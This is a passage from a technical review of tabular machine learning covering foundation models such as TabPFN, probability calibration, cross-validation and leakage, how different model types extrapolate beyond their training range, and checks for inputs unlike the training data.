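| Loss, 130 loans ($R^2$) | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
| Loss, 4,600 loans ($R^2$) | 0.576 | 0.550 | – |

The loss figures come from four further datasets. With even fewer loans, the results for predicting default were too noisy to rank the models clearly. Some of the gap in small samples may also arise because the researchers did not tune CatBoost, whose standard settings may not suit a few hundred rows. Making defaults rarer had a similar effect to shrinking the sample. When the researchers removed defaulters until they made up only 0.25% of borrowers, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost rose from about 0.012 to 0.035, and CatBoost fell slightly behind logistic regression.

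A small sample often comes from only one or two places, which can cancel the foundation models' advantage. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study that Prior Labs staff co-wrote, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. The three foundation models led on small tables with random splits, but conventional models did better when the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. According to Prior Labs, version 3.5 has closed this gap for tables up to 100,000 rows. On the full benchmark, tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data, data split by time and very large tables.

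### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

In the credit-risk comparison, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets. On average, its mean predicted risk was 1.42 percentage points below the actual default rate, so a bank with 10,000 loans would underestimate its defaults by 142. CatBoost's predictions were 1.27 points too high on average, and logistic regression's were off by only 0.08 points.

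A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model predicts half of every borrower's true risk, the order and the AUC are unchanged, but the bank sets aside half the money it needs. The Brier score, another common measure, can also fail to reveal poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). If a model's predictions are otherwise well calibrated, shifting them all by 1.42 percentage points adds only about 0.0002 to the score. TabPFN-3 scored better than CatBoost despite its bias (0.125 against 0.133, where lower is better).

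Logistic regression estimates average risk well because, with an intercept and no penalty, its fitted predictions average exactly the event rate in the training data. TabPFN's single pass does not enforce this match. Its bias in average risk may not matter much for deciding which applicants to refuse, but Baesens and colleagues recommend a separate calibration step for setting provisions against losses.

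### A test against known risks

Real data make calibration hard to measure because they contain outcomes but not risks. A patient who survived may have had a 5% or a 60% risk of dying. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) therefore uses simulated patients with known risks. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan on 8 October 2026, before the main run.

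The study compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with Firth logistic regression, adjusted so that its average predicted risk equals the event rate in the sample. It used 58 fixed scenarios. The 48 core scenarios had eight predictors and covered every combination of four shapes of relationship, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four sample sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). The other ten added difficulties such as extreme values or 22 useless columns. The study also drew these settings at random for a further 1,000 designs, with 4 to 30 predictors and 150 to 4,000 patients.

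The main measure was the calibration error, which is the average gap between a predicted risk and the typical true risk of patients with that prediction. Ebrahim called two models equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference in their errors lay within 0.01 either way, or within 0.003 when 3% of patients had the event. For the calibration slope, the margin was about 10%. The core scenarios gave these results against Firth regression:

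| Measure | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 44 equivalent, 4 better | 40 equivalent, 4 better, 4 worse | 44 equivalent, 2 better, 2 inconclusive |
| Calibration slope | 37 equivalent, 4 better, 7 inconclusive | 36 equivalent, 4 better, 8 inconclusive | 36 equivalent, 4 better, 8 inconclusive |

All the "better" results came from samples of 200 patients with a 3% event rate, or about six events each. Firth regression's predictions were far too extreme in these samples, with a typical calibration slope of 0.53 when the relationship was linear.

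The foundation models did better in the random designs. Their calibration error was lower than Firth regression's by more than 0.01 in 25% of designs for TabICLv2 and 38% for Mitra-v2, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. It was never higher by that much. Their slopes were closer to 1, by more than the margin, in 55% to 63% of designs and further away in 4% to 5%. Each design had only one sample, so Ebrahim calculated these shares from a smooth curve fitted to the results. Mitra-v2's share is probably too high, because it leaves out 171 of the larger designs, which did not fit in the computer's graphics memory.

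The two sets of results differ partly because the foundation models gained most in small samples with many predictors, and the core scenarios had only eight predictors. Firth's penalty is mild, so with 30 predictors and a few hundred patients it leaves a lot of overfitting. A stronger ridge penalty might close some of the gap with the foundation models, but the comparison across random designs used only Firth regression. The equivalence margins also hide some differences. In 12 of the 48 core scenarios, even the true risks did not count as better than Firth regression.

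The claim in Ebrahim's title therefore seems right for a study with about eight well-chosen predictors and at least 500 patients, where a foundation model does little to improve calibration. It is too pessimistic for a small sample with dozens of predictors.

Every model still needed a large sample. Ebrahim counted a fitted model as adequate if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, and its intercept was close to ideal. With 3,000 patients, Firth regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were adequate in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at 3%. The Riley criterion, which aims for an average slope of 0.9, requires only 323 to 1,845 patients in the core scenarios.

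TabICLv2 did much worse, at 8% to 39% and 1% to 3%, and most of the difference seems to come from one default setting. The program divides the network's log-odds by a "temperature" of 0.9 before converting them to probabilities. This makes the predictions more extreme, so a risk of 3% becomes 2.1% and a risk of 80% becomes 82%. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, changing the temperature to 1 raised the share of adequate models from between 8% and 13% to between 62% and 71%.

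### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities using a separate sample of patients from the place where it will be used. The usual method fits the same regression that measures the calibration slope and uses its result as the new prediction:

$$\text{new log-odds}=a+b\times\text{old log-odds}.$$

As long as $b$ is positive, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. If only the overall event rate has changed, adjusting $a$ and leaving $b$ at 1 may be enough.

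Ebrahim also tested this on real patients, in an analysis labelled exploratory because it departed from the registered plan. In a stroke trial, 80% of British patients were dead or dependent on others after six months, against 55% in other countries. Models developed on the British patients mispredicted risks in the other countries by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. The foundation models needed this correction as much as Firth regression did.

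Recalibrating on too few patients makes predictions worse, because $a$ and $b$ must be estimated from those patients. In the simulations with 500 training patients, a linear relationship and a 10% event rate, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on 100 patients, about ten of whom had the event, raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. When the original model was trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibrating on even 500 patients added 0.4 to 1.1 points to the error of TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and Firth regression. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a series of rising steps instead of a line, gave the worst results with both 100 and 500 patients.

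### How precise a small test is

If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent test cases, the 95% margin around that score is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 80% on a test, the margin of error is 11 percentage points with 50 test cases and 2.5 points with 1,000. With 50 cases, the model's true accuracy could be as low as 69% or as high as 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

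Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise than testing them on different cases, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. Detecting a modest difference still takes many cases. Suppose one model gets 42 of 50 cases right, another gets 38, and they disagree on eight. The first is then right on six of those eight and the second on two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

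The AUC is noisier still. With 100 loans and 22 defaults, an AUC of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.13 by the usual approximation, nearly nine times TabPFN-3's average lead over CatBoost. A lender with 100 loans can't tell from them which model is better. Comparisons on many other datasets are a better guide.

Calibration is also hard to check on small samples. The Cox test checks whether the best recalibration would leave a model's predictions unchanged, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In Ebrahim's simulations, most of which used at least 1,000 test patients, the test detected an average error of five percentage points about 98% of the time, but an error of one point only about 40% of the time.

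### Repeated and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation gets more test cases out of a small sample. An agent with 60 sales can divide them into five groups of 12, fit the model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every sale has served once as a test case. The score is then based on 60 cases instead of 12. It still depends on how the sales are grouped, so it helps to reshuffle them several times and average the results. *Beyond IID* uses 20 repetitions of three-fold cross-validation for datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, but only three for those with more than 2,500. Repetition can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, because every repetition uses the same 60 sales.

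The model with the best cross-validation score tends to look better than it is, as with a single held-out set. If twenty models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best score among them on 50 test cases will average about 90%. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by putting one cross-validation inside another. The outer loop sets aside a test group. The inner loop divides the remaining data into its own groups, compares all candidate models and settings on them, and picks the best. The chosen model, refitted on all the data outside the test group, then predicts the test cases. The average result over the outer loop estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings. To get the model for use, the agent runs the same procedure on all 60 sales.

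For its smallest datasets, *Beyond IID* tunes models with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation in the inner loop, so each candidate setting requires 25 fits in each of 60 outer splits, or 1,500 in total. A foundation model at its default settings needs no inner loop, which also reduces the risk of choosing settings that scored well by luck.

### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test cases influences the model. It can easily happen when researchers select variables before splitting the data. Suppose a study has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 gene measurements that are pure noise. By chance, about 20 genes will have a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.4 with the illness. If the researchers pick those 20 using all the patients and then cross-validate a model built on them, it will classify well over 90% of the patients correctly. On new patients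 it would be right half the time. The genes fit the test patients too, because the researchers used those patients to choose them.

The remedy is to repeat the selection within each training fold, without using the test patients. The cross-validated accuracy then comes out near 50%, as it should. The same applies to anything else the analyst estimates from the data, such as the average used to replace a missing value. Baesens and colleagues computed all such quantities from the training part of each fold. They also removed extreme values only from the training part, because a lender can't discard unusual applicants.

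Pretraining can also cause leakage, because a foundation model's training data may include the test data. Pretraining on simulated tables largely avoids this problem. Baesens and colleagues found that two of their nine foundation models had been trained on real tables, but those tables overlapped little with the test datasets, and neither model was among the leaders. The risk is greater for time-series models, which are often trained on public records. Prior Labs reports that one forecasting benchmark flags possible leakage in 28% of its tasks for the model Moirai-2.0.

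### Why small studies report high scores

Published scores can be too high even when every study avoids leakage. Suppose many teams each test a model on 50 patients, every model has a true accuracy of 70%, and only the teams that score at least 75% publish. About 22% of the teams will reach that score by luck, and their published accuracies will average about 79%. If each team had 1,000 test patients, fewer than one in a thousand would reach 75%.

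## What each kind of model predicts outside its training range

More examples improve a model's predictions inside the training range, but they can't show what happens outside it. A model's predictions there depend on how it computes its output, so for most kinds of model an analyst can work them out in advance.

### One curve, five models

Suppose an analyst fits five models to many exact examples of $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 10. The analyst then uses each model to predict $y$ at $x = 20$, where the correct value is 400.

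| Model | Prediction at $x = 20$ | Behaviour beyond $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, forest or boosted trees | about 100 | stays at the value of the last leaf |
| Least-squares line | 183 | follows one line fitted to all the data |
| ReLU network | about 300 | keeps the slope it had at the edge |
| Gaussian process, local kernel | 0 or 33 | returns to its prior mean |
| Regression with an $x^2$ column | 400 | follows the true formula |

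If a decision tree's last split is at 9.8, every larger $x$ falls in the same leaf. The average training output in that leaf is 98, so the tree predicts 98 at 10, at 20 and at 2,000. Forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, so their predictions are also flat beyond the training range.

The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is 83.3/8.33 = 10. The line passes through the average point (5, 33.3), so its equation is $y = 10x - 16.7$, which gives 183 at $x = 20$.

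The last straight piece of a ReLU network's output continues indefinitely. The curve has a slope of 20 at $x = 10$, so a network that matches it there predicts 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 at $x = 20$. A real network's slope will vary, and if its last piece runs from 8 to 10, the slope is 18 and the prediction is 280. Training can also leave a few bends beyond 10, where there are no training examples to correct them, so two networks trained on the same data will usually make different predictions.

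A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between the new input and each training input. Its prediction is

$$m + \sum_{i} w_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

where $m$ is the prior mean, which is the prediction it would make without any data, and the weights $w_i$ come from fitting the examples. The kernel $k$ measures similarity. The usual choice is $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, which is local, meaning that it fades with distance. If the length scale $\ell$ is 2, the similarity between 20 and the nearest training input is $e^{-12.5}$, or about four in a million. The sum practically vanishes and leaves $m$, which is 0 by default in many programs, or 33 if the program first subtracts the average training output. Programs usually fit $\ell$ to the data, and a curve as smooth as this one leads to a large $\ell$. The prediction can then rise well above 100 before it turns back.

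The regression with an $x^2$ column is right only because the analyst supplied the right formula.

### Trees stay at their last value

freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) demonstrates this with 100 points scattered around the line $y = 3 + 0.3x$, with $x$ up to about 100. At $x = 150$ the line reaches 48. A single tree put every $x$ above 84 in one leaf with the value 31, and a random forest and XGBoost also stayed at around 31. Linear regression and a small neural network continued the upward trend.

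A forest can never predict more than the highest output in its training data, because it only averages those outputs. Boosted trees sometimes can. For example, if large houses and central houses both sell at a premium, but no house in the training data is both large and central, boosting may add the two premiums when it predicts the price of a large, central house.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, measured how much this matters on 100 tables made from school mathematics problems. In each table, a program computes the answer exactly from the numbers in the row. They trained models on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and tested them on the 26 rows with the highest. They scored predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the test outputs. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the test average,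 and negative for a model that does worse than that.

The four tree ensembles had median $R^2$ values between −5.2 and −3.4. Predicting the highest training answer every time scored −1.67, so the trees' predictions were below that answer on most of these rows. Quadratic regression scored 0.94 and TabPFN v2.5 scored 0.76. TabPFN has no fixed rule for continuing a curve, but it can evidently follow a trend past the highest training answer. However, it got only 7.8% of the answers exactly right. Even with sixteen times as many training rows, the trees got at most 0.5% of the answers right.

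In 82% of the test rows, every input was within its own column's training range. The answers were high because of combinations of inputs, such as a high price with a large quantity. Checking the columns one at a time would have revealed nothing unusual in most of these rows.

### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Xu and colleagues proved a general version of the ReLU result. Take any direction $v$ from the origin, which is the input where every column is zero, and move the input outwards along it, to $tv$ with growing $t$. For any further step $h > 0$, the network's output $f$ satisfies

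$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The slope therefore settles at a constant $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and on the training data. Any ReLU network eventually becomes straight because it has finitely many linear pieces. The theorem also shows that the gap between the current slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The proof assumes a two-layer network (one hidden layer) trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) explain in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that the average prediction of such a network, once fully trained, follows the Gaussian process formula with a kernel that depends only on the network's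 architecture. The local kernel in the $x^2$ example fades with distance, so the prediction returns to the prior mean. The kernel of a ReLU network instead grows in proportion to the size of the input, so the prediction follows a straight line.

Xu and colleagues found much the same behaviour in real networks, which have finite width and take finite training steps, when they varied the depth, width and training settings. Outside the training range, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions along a given direction. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

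The theorem concerns inputs far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that the same kernel extrapolates quadratically to a new input very close to the origin. This could matter if the training data surround the origin but include no points near it.

### Why a linear target can still go wrong

Suppose house prices are a weighted sum of the columns. Linear regression has a single weight per column, so a modest number of varied examples determines its predictions everywhere. A ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, so examples in one direction may do little to determine its predictions in another.

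A second theorem by Xu and colleagues gives a condition under which the network learns a linear target correctly. The training range must contain a connected region that extends from the origin in every direction, as a box around the origin does. Under the same assumptions as before, the network then converges to the true linear function as the number of examples grows, even for inputs far outside the training range. In their experiments, the error was small when the training data met this condition and much larger when one column never varied or some columns took only negative values.

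Floor areas and ages are never negative, so an estate agent's raw columns would not meet the condition. Subtracting each column's average before training moves the origin to the middle of the data, which will often be enough to meet it, though not if a column never varies.

### Other activations and layer normalisation

Rocha and colleagues trained networks with different activations on $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, where the slope at the right-hand edge is 6. One network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but some units rose to the right and others to the left, so the network kept rising in both directions. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Between $x = 3$ and $x = 6$, it followed the curve better than the ReLU network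 did.

A network with sigmoid units, which flatten on both sides, levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and near 23 on the other. The curve's value at both edges of that range is 9, so a network that levels off doesn't necessarily do so at the last value in the data.

Layer normalisation also makes a network's predictions level off. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values doesn't change the result. Ziomek and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer anywhere keeps the average prediction bounded for every input. Without one, the prediction grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments on simple curves, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of networks with layer normalisation soon flattened.

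The researchers also compared the two on 45,730 protein structures. They trained the models to predict a measure of structural similarity on proteins with a surface area below a cutoff, then tested them on larger ones. On held-out small proteins, all the models had an $R^2$ between 0.58 and 0.61. On the large ones, networks with layer normalisation had 0.50, the plain network 0.31 and XGBoost 0.27. The plain network made more extreme predictions, which were often wrong. XGBoost can't make such extreme predictions but still did slightly worse, so a bounded output is not enough by itself to make predictions accurate outside the training range. The plain network could have done best on a target that keeps rising beyond that range.

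### Networks for images and text drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' predictions moved towards a constant as images or texts became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best constant guess, the single prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. For squared loss it is the average output, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training set.

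The study covered eight datasets. The changes included added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions were to the constant. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less certain about those anyway.

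Their explanation is that training shapes each layer's weights to respond to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds, and in the trained networks these constants alone gave almost exactly the best constant guess.

Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. Images deliberately altered to fool a classifier produced larger signals than normal images did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions drifted as expected if the pictures were blurred, but it predicted higher ages if they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

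When the drift does occur, a developer can use it. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action. Naming the right one of ten classes earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. Naming a class at random earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so a network that drifts to the best constant guess will decline. The network declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images had no option to decline.

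### When to expect a line and when a constant

The results of Xu and Kang are compatible because they involve different ways of leaving the training range. In Xu's theorem, the input grows larger along a fixed direction. Replacing a photograph with a sketch keeps the pixel values within their usual limits but leaves fewer of the patterns that the network responds to. Xu's theorem also allows a different slope in each direction, and a slope can be close to zero. Ziomek and colleagues add that for inputs with very many dimensions and ordinary size, the network's kernel is nearly constant, which would make the network's predictions nearly constant too.

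Two further differences, according to Rocha and colleagues, are that many image networks contain normalisation layers and that a classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

Outside the training range, a plain ReLU network that predicts a number from a few columns is therefore more likely to continue in a straight line, while the predictions of a network that reads images or text are more likely to drift towards the training average. The drift is harder to notice, because an average price for a very unusual house looks reasonable, whereas a predicted price of €40 million is obviously wrong.

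### Fuel use in shipping

Two studies from 2026 report failures of tree-based models on practical tasks and discuss extrapolation as the cause. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, predicted the yearly fuel use of cargo ships from tracking data and ship characteristics. They had 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal and ore. Every model they fitted to the data from 2019 and 2020 predicted total fuel use in 2021 to within a few percent, while the standard engineering formula was 6.5% too high.

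The researchers then recomputed the predictions with all speeds at sea changed by the same percentage. In the engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed. A slower ship also sails for longer, so the main engine's fuel use over a fixed distance rises roughly with the square of speed, and sailing 10% slower saves about 19% of that fuel. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use. In a cost-benefit calculation, slower sailing was profitable when fuel use came from models that followed the formula, but lost money when it came from the pure machine-learning models.

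Extrapolation explains only a modest part of the missing response to speed. Kasahara and colleagues tested this by retraining the models to predict the formula's own output instead of reported fuel use, so the correct response was known. The tree-based models then followed the formula fairly well and departed from it mainly at the extremes, with boosting departing the most. If the main problem were that a tree predicts a constant value within each leaf, these models should also have barely responded to speed. Few of the altered records were unusual, either. Even with speeds cut by 20%, only 10% of them were farther from the centre of the data than 95% of the original records.

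Part of the flatness may be real. The formula's speed response is an assumption, because nobody observed the same ships making the same voyages at other speeds. When the researchers held out the slowest or the fastest quarter of the dry bulk carriers, the machine-learning models predicted the reported fuel use considerably better than models tied to the formula's speed response. But that test compares different ships, so it does not show how one ship's fuel use changes when it slows down.

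The signs of constant extrapolation are clearer for ship size. Tree-based models trained without the largest quarter of ships underestimated those ships' fuel use, and models trained without the smallest quarter overestimated theirs. Trees should make both errors, because each leaf predicts a constant value. Tree-based models trained on dry bulk carriers also predicted far too little fuel for container ships, which use more than four times as much on average. This is harder to interpret because the two types also differ in their hulls and engines.

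### Alarm thresholds in a 4G network

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a much larger failure. The study used ten days of records from 10,648 cells, the units of radio coverage in a mobile network. The researchers trained four models on the first seven days to predict suitable alarm settings and tested them on the last three. One setting was the number of minutes a cell may be inactive before an alarm goes off. XGBoost's predictions of this setting had an $R^2$ of −113, meaning that their mean squared error was 114 times the variance of the true values. The other three models, all neural networks, had $R^2$ values between 0.70 and 0.85.

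The paper attributes this to extrapolation. On the most extreme test day, a feature measuring total inactive time reached 15.3, about double its training maximum of 7.5. Raising a feature beyond its training maximum doesn't change a tree's prediction.

The reported errors do not fit this explanation well. XGBoost's mean absolute error was 143.3 minutes, and its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 144.0. The two can be this close only if nearly all the errors are about the same size. If the model had failed on the extreme day and predicted the other two days well, the extreme day would have to make up about 99% of the test rows.

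The figures also imply that the errors varied by about 13 minutes, as much as the true values did. A model would produce this pattern if it returned nearly the same number for every row and that number was 143 minutes off. Extrapolation could still be responsible if the cause was a feature tied to the date, which would be outside the training range on all three test days. A mistake in scaling the data could have the same effect. The paper doesn't give errors for individual days, so it is unclear whether the model also failed on the two less extreme ones.

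## Checking whether a new input is outside the training data

In the 4G study, one feature reached about double its training maximum, which a simple comparison with the training data would have revealed. Other unusual inputs are harder to spot. An analyst can check whether each feature is within its training range, whether the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, how far it is from the nearest training examples, or whether a classifier can tell new inputs from training inputs.

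### The range of each feature

The simplest check flags a new input if any feature (an input column) is outside its range in the training data. This catches typing errors and changed units, but not unusual combinations of values. If the training data include homes of 30 to 250 square metres with one to eight bedrooms, a flat of 40 square metres with eight bedrooms passes. Most of the test rows in the school mathematics tables would also pass.

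With many features, the check raises too many alarms instead. Suppose a new input comes from the same distribution as the $n$ training points. For a continuous feature, its value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order, so it is the lowest or the highest with probability $2/(n+1)$. With $d$ independent features, the chance that at least one value is outside its range is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}.$$

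A simple check flags a new input if any feature falls outside the range seen in training. With 1,000 training points and independent features, it would flag about 2% of ordinary inputs with 10 features and 63% with 500. Before relying on the check, an analyst should run it on held-out cases from the original data to see how often it flags ordinary inputs. A value 1% above the training maximum is also much less worrying than one at double the maximum.

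### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training data consists of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two features, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A hull check would flag the eight-bedroom flat unless some weighted average of the training homes had that little space and that many bedrooms. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software package for chemistry, includes the range and the hull among its 11 checks of whether a molecule resembles the training molecules.

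The hull can contain large gaps. If an agent has sold only small flats and large villas, a medium-sized house may be inside the hull even though the agent has never sold anything like it. The same happens in environmental mapping, where field samples often come from a few densely studied areas. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) argue in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that predicting in a wide gap between such areas is difficult in much the same ways as predicting for a new region.

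### Why nearly every point is outside the hull in high dimensions

With many features, new points usually fall outside the convex hull of the training data even if the distribution has not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. Training points rarely surround a new point that close to the edge.

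Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, built a broader argument on this. They cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point is inside the convex hull of $N$ training points tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

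Balestriero and colleagues argue that whether a new point is likely to be inside the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the number of ways the data vary. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it bends through 100 dimensions, a new point on it is still likely to be outside the hull of the others. New images can therefore be outside the hull even though real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The researchers also tested ImageNet photographs, using features from a trained network. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% were inside, and with 30, only 1% were. The network has 512 features. Since networks of this kind classify new photographs well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure.

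Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether test inputs fall inside the hull of the training data depends on the space used to represent them. The study used small networks that classified handwritten digits or colour photographs and had 128 features in their last hidden layer. A second network compressed these features into four or eight numbers and restored them with little loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull.

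When the second network represented each image with 16 numbers, only about half the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot could therefore test whether errors were better predicted by an image being outside the hull or by its distance to the nearest training image. Distance was the better predictor. Images far from any training image were misclassified more often even if they were inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly.

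Both studies therefore conclude that the hull is a poor guide to errors. The evidence for distance is limited, because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. Some measures of distance also did not show the pattern for simple networks on the colour photographs.

There is also a theoretical reason to measure distance in the model's own terms. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a theorem that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. It shows that a network trained by gradient descent in very small steps predicts its initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's influence depends on its errors during training and on the similarity

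$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This is large if the same small changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. Two photographs can differ in nearly every pixel and still be similar in this sense.

### Distance to the training data

Plain distance from the training data becomes uninformative when there are many features. With 500 independent Gaussian features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary points are about 31.6 apart, give or take 1. If a new point is ordinary in 499 features but five standard deviations from the mean in the other, its typical distance from a training point rises only to 32.0. A check based on distance can therefore miss the unusual value, even when the prediction depends mainly on that feature.

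For maps, Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, address this by weighting each feature by its importance to the model. Their "area of applicability" is the region where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. The method has four steps:

1. Rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiply it by its importance. For a random forest, importance is the rise in error when the analyst shuffles that feature's values.
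2. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest training point, and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Compute the same index for each training point, using only neighbours from other cross-validation folds.
4. Flag the new point if its index is above the 95th percentile of the training values.

The published version of the method has a different cut-off. *waywiser* (2023), a software package for spatial models, describes it as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

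Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations on a map of Europe, in which they trained random forests on 25 to 100 sampled locations. In one example with 50 locations, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the dissimilarity index and the true error was 0.71 with importance weights and 0.62 without them. These simulations were an easy test for the method, because the outcome was an exact function of the climate data and nearly all errors came from gaps in the sample. Distance would explain less of the error if the outcomes were noisy.

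The index depends only on the nearest training point, so a single odd example can make a whole region appear to be covered by the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance. The index also changes if the analyst replaces a feature with its logarithm, even though a random forest's predictions stay practically the same.

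Distance from the training data also predicts errors better in some tasks than in others. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) describes a search for materials that hold their electrons unusually tightly or loosely, in which predictions became less accurate and their error bars less reliable as this distance grew. But Kasahara and colleagues found little relation between distance and error in their tree-based models of ships' fuel use. They also warn that although a large distance shows that an input is outside the training data, a small distance does not prove that it is inside.

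In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tested whether learned features make distance from the training data a better guide to prediction error. They predicted tree height and ground elevation from numerical summaries of satellite images, holding out 88 sets of places for each target. They measured distance both in the original summaries and in a learned code in which only a few features are active at each place. For tree height, distance in the learned code ranked the errors better than distance in the original summaries in 77 of the 88 tests with one kind of summary and 75 with another. For elevation, it brought no overall gain. With the first kind of summary, a random code without learned features improved the ranking for tree height just as much, so the benefit there came from having few active features. An analyst should therefore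 check any distance measure against held-out errors on the task itself.

### A classifier that separates old inputs from new

An analyst with a batch of new inputs can train a classifier to tell them from the model's training inputs, as Kang and colleagues did with their test images. If its AUC on held-out inputs is close to 0.5, the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. If the AUC is high, the analyst can see what has changed by checking which features the classifier relies on. This can reveal gaps in the training data, unusual combinations of features, and changes in how common each kind of input is.

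The classifier's probability $c(x)$ that an input is new also gives an estimate of how much more common that input has become:

$$w(x)=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

A high AUC does not always mean the model will predict poorly, because the classifier can separate the training data from the new inputs perfectly by a date or serial number that has no bearing on the outcome. This check also needs many new inputs, so it is of little use for judging the first unusual case.

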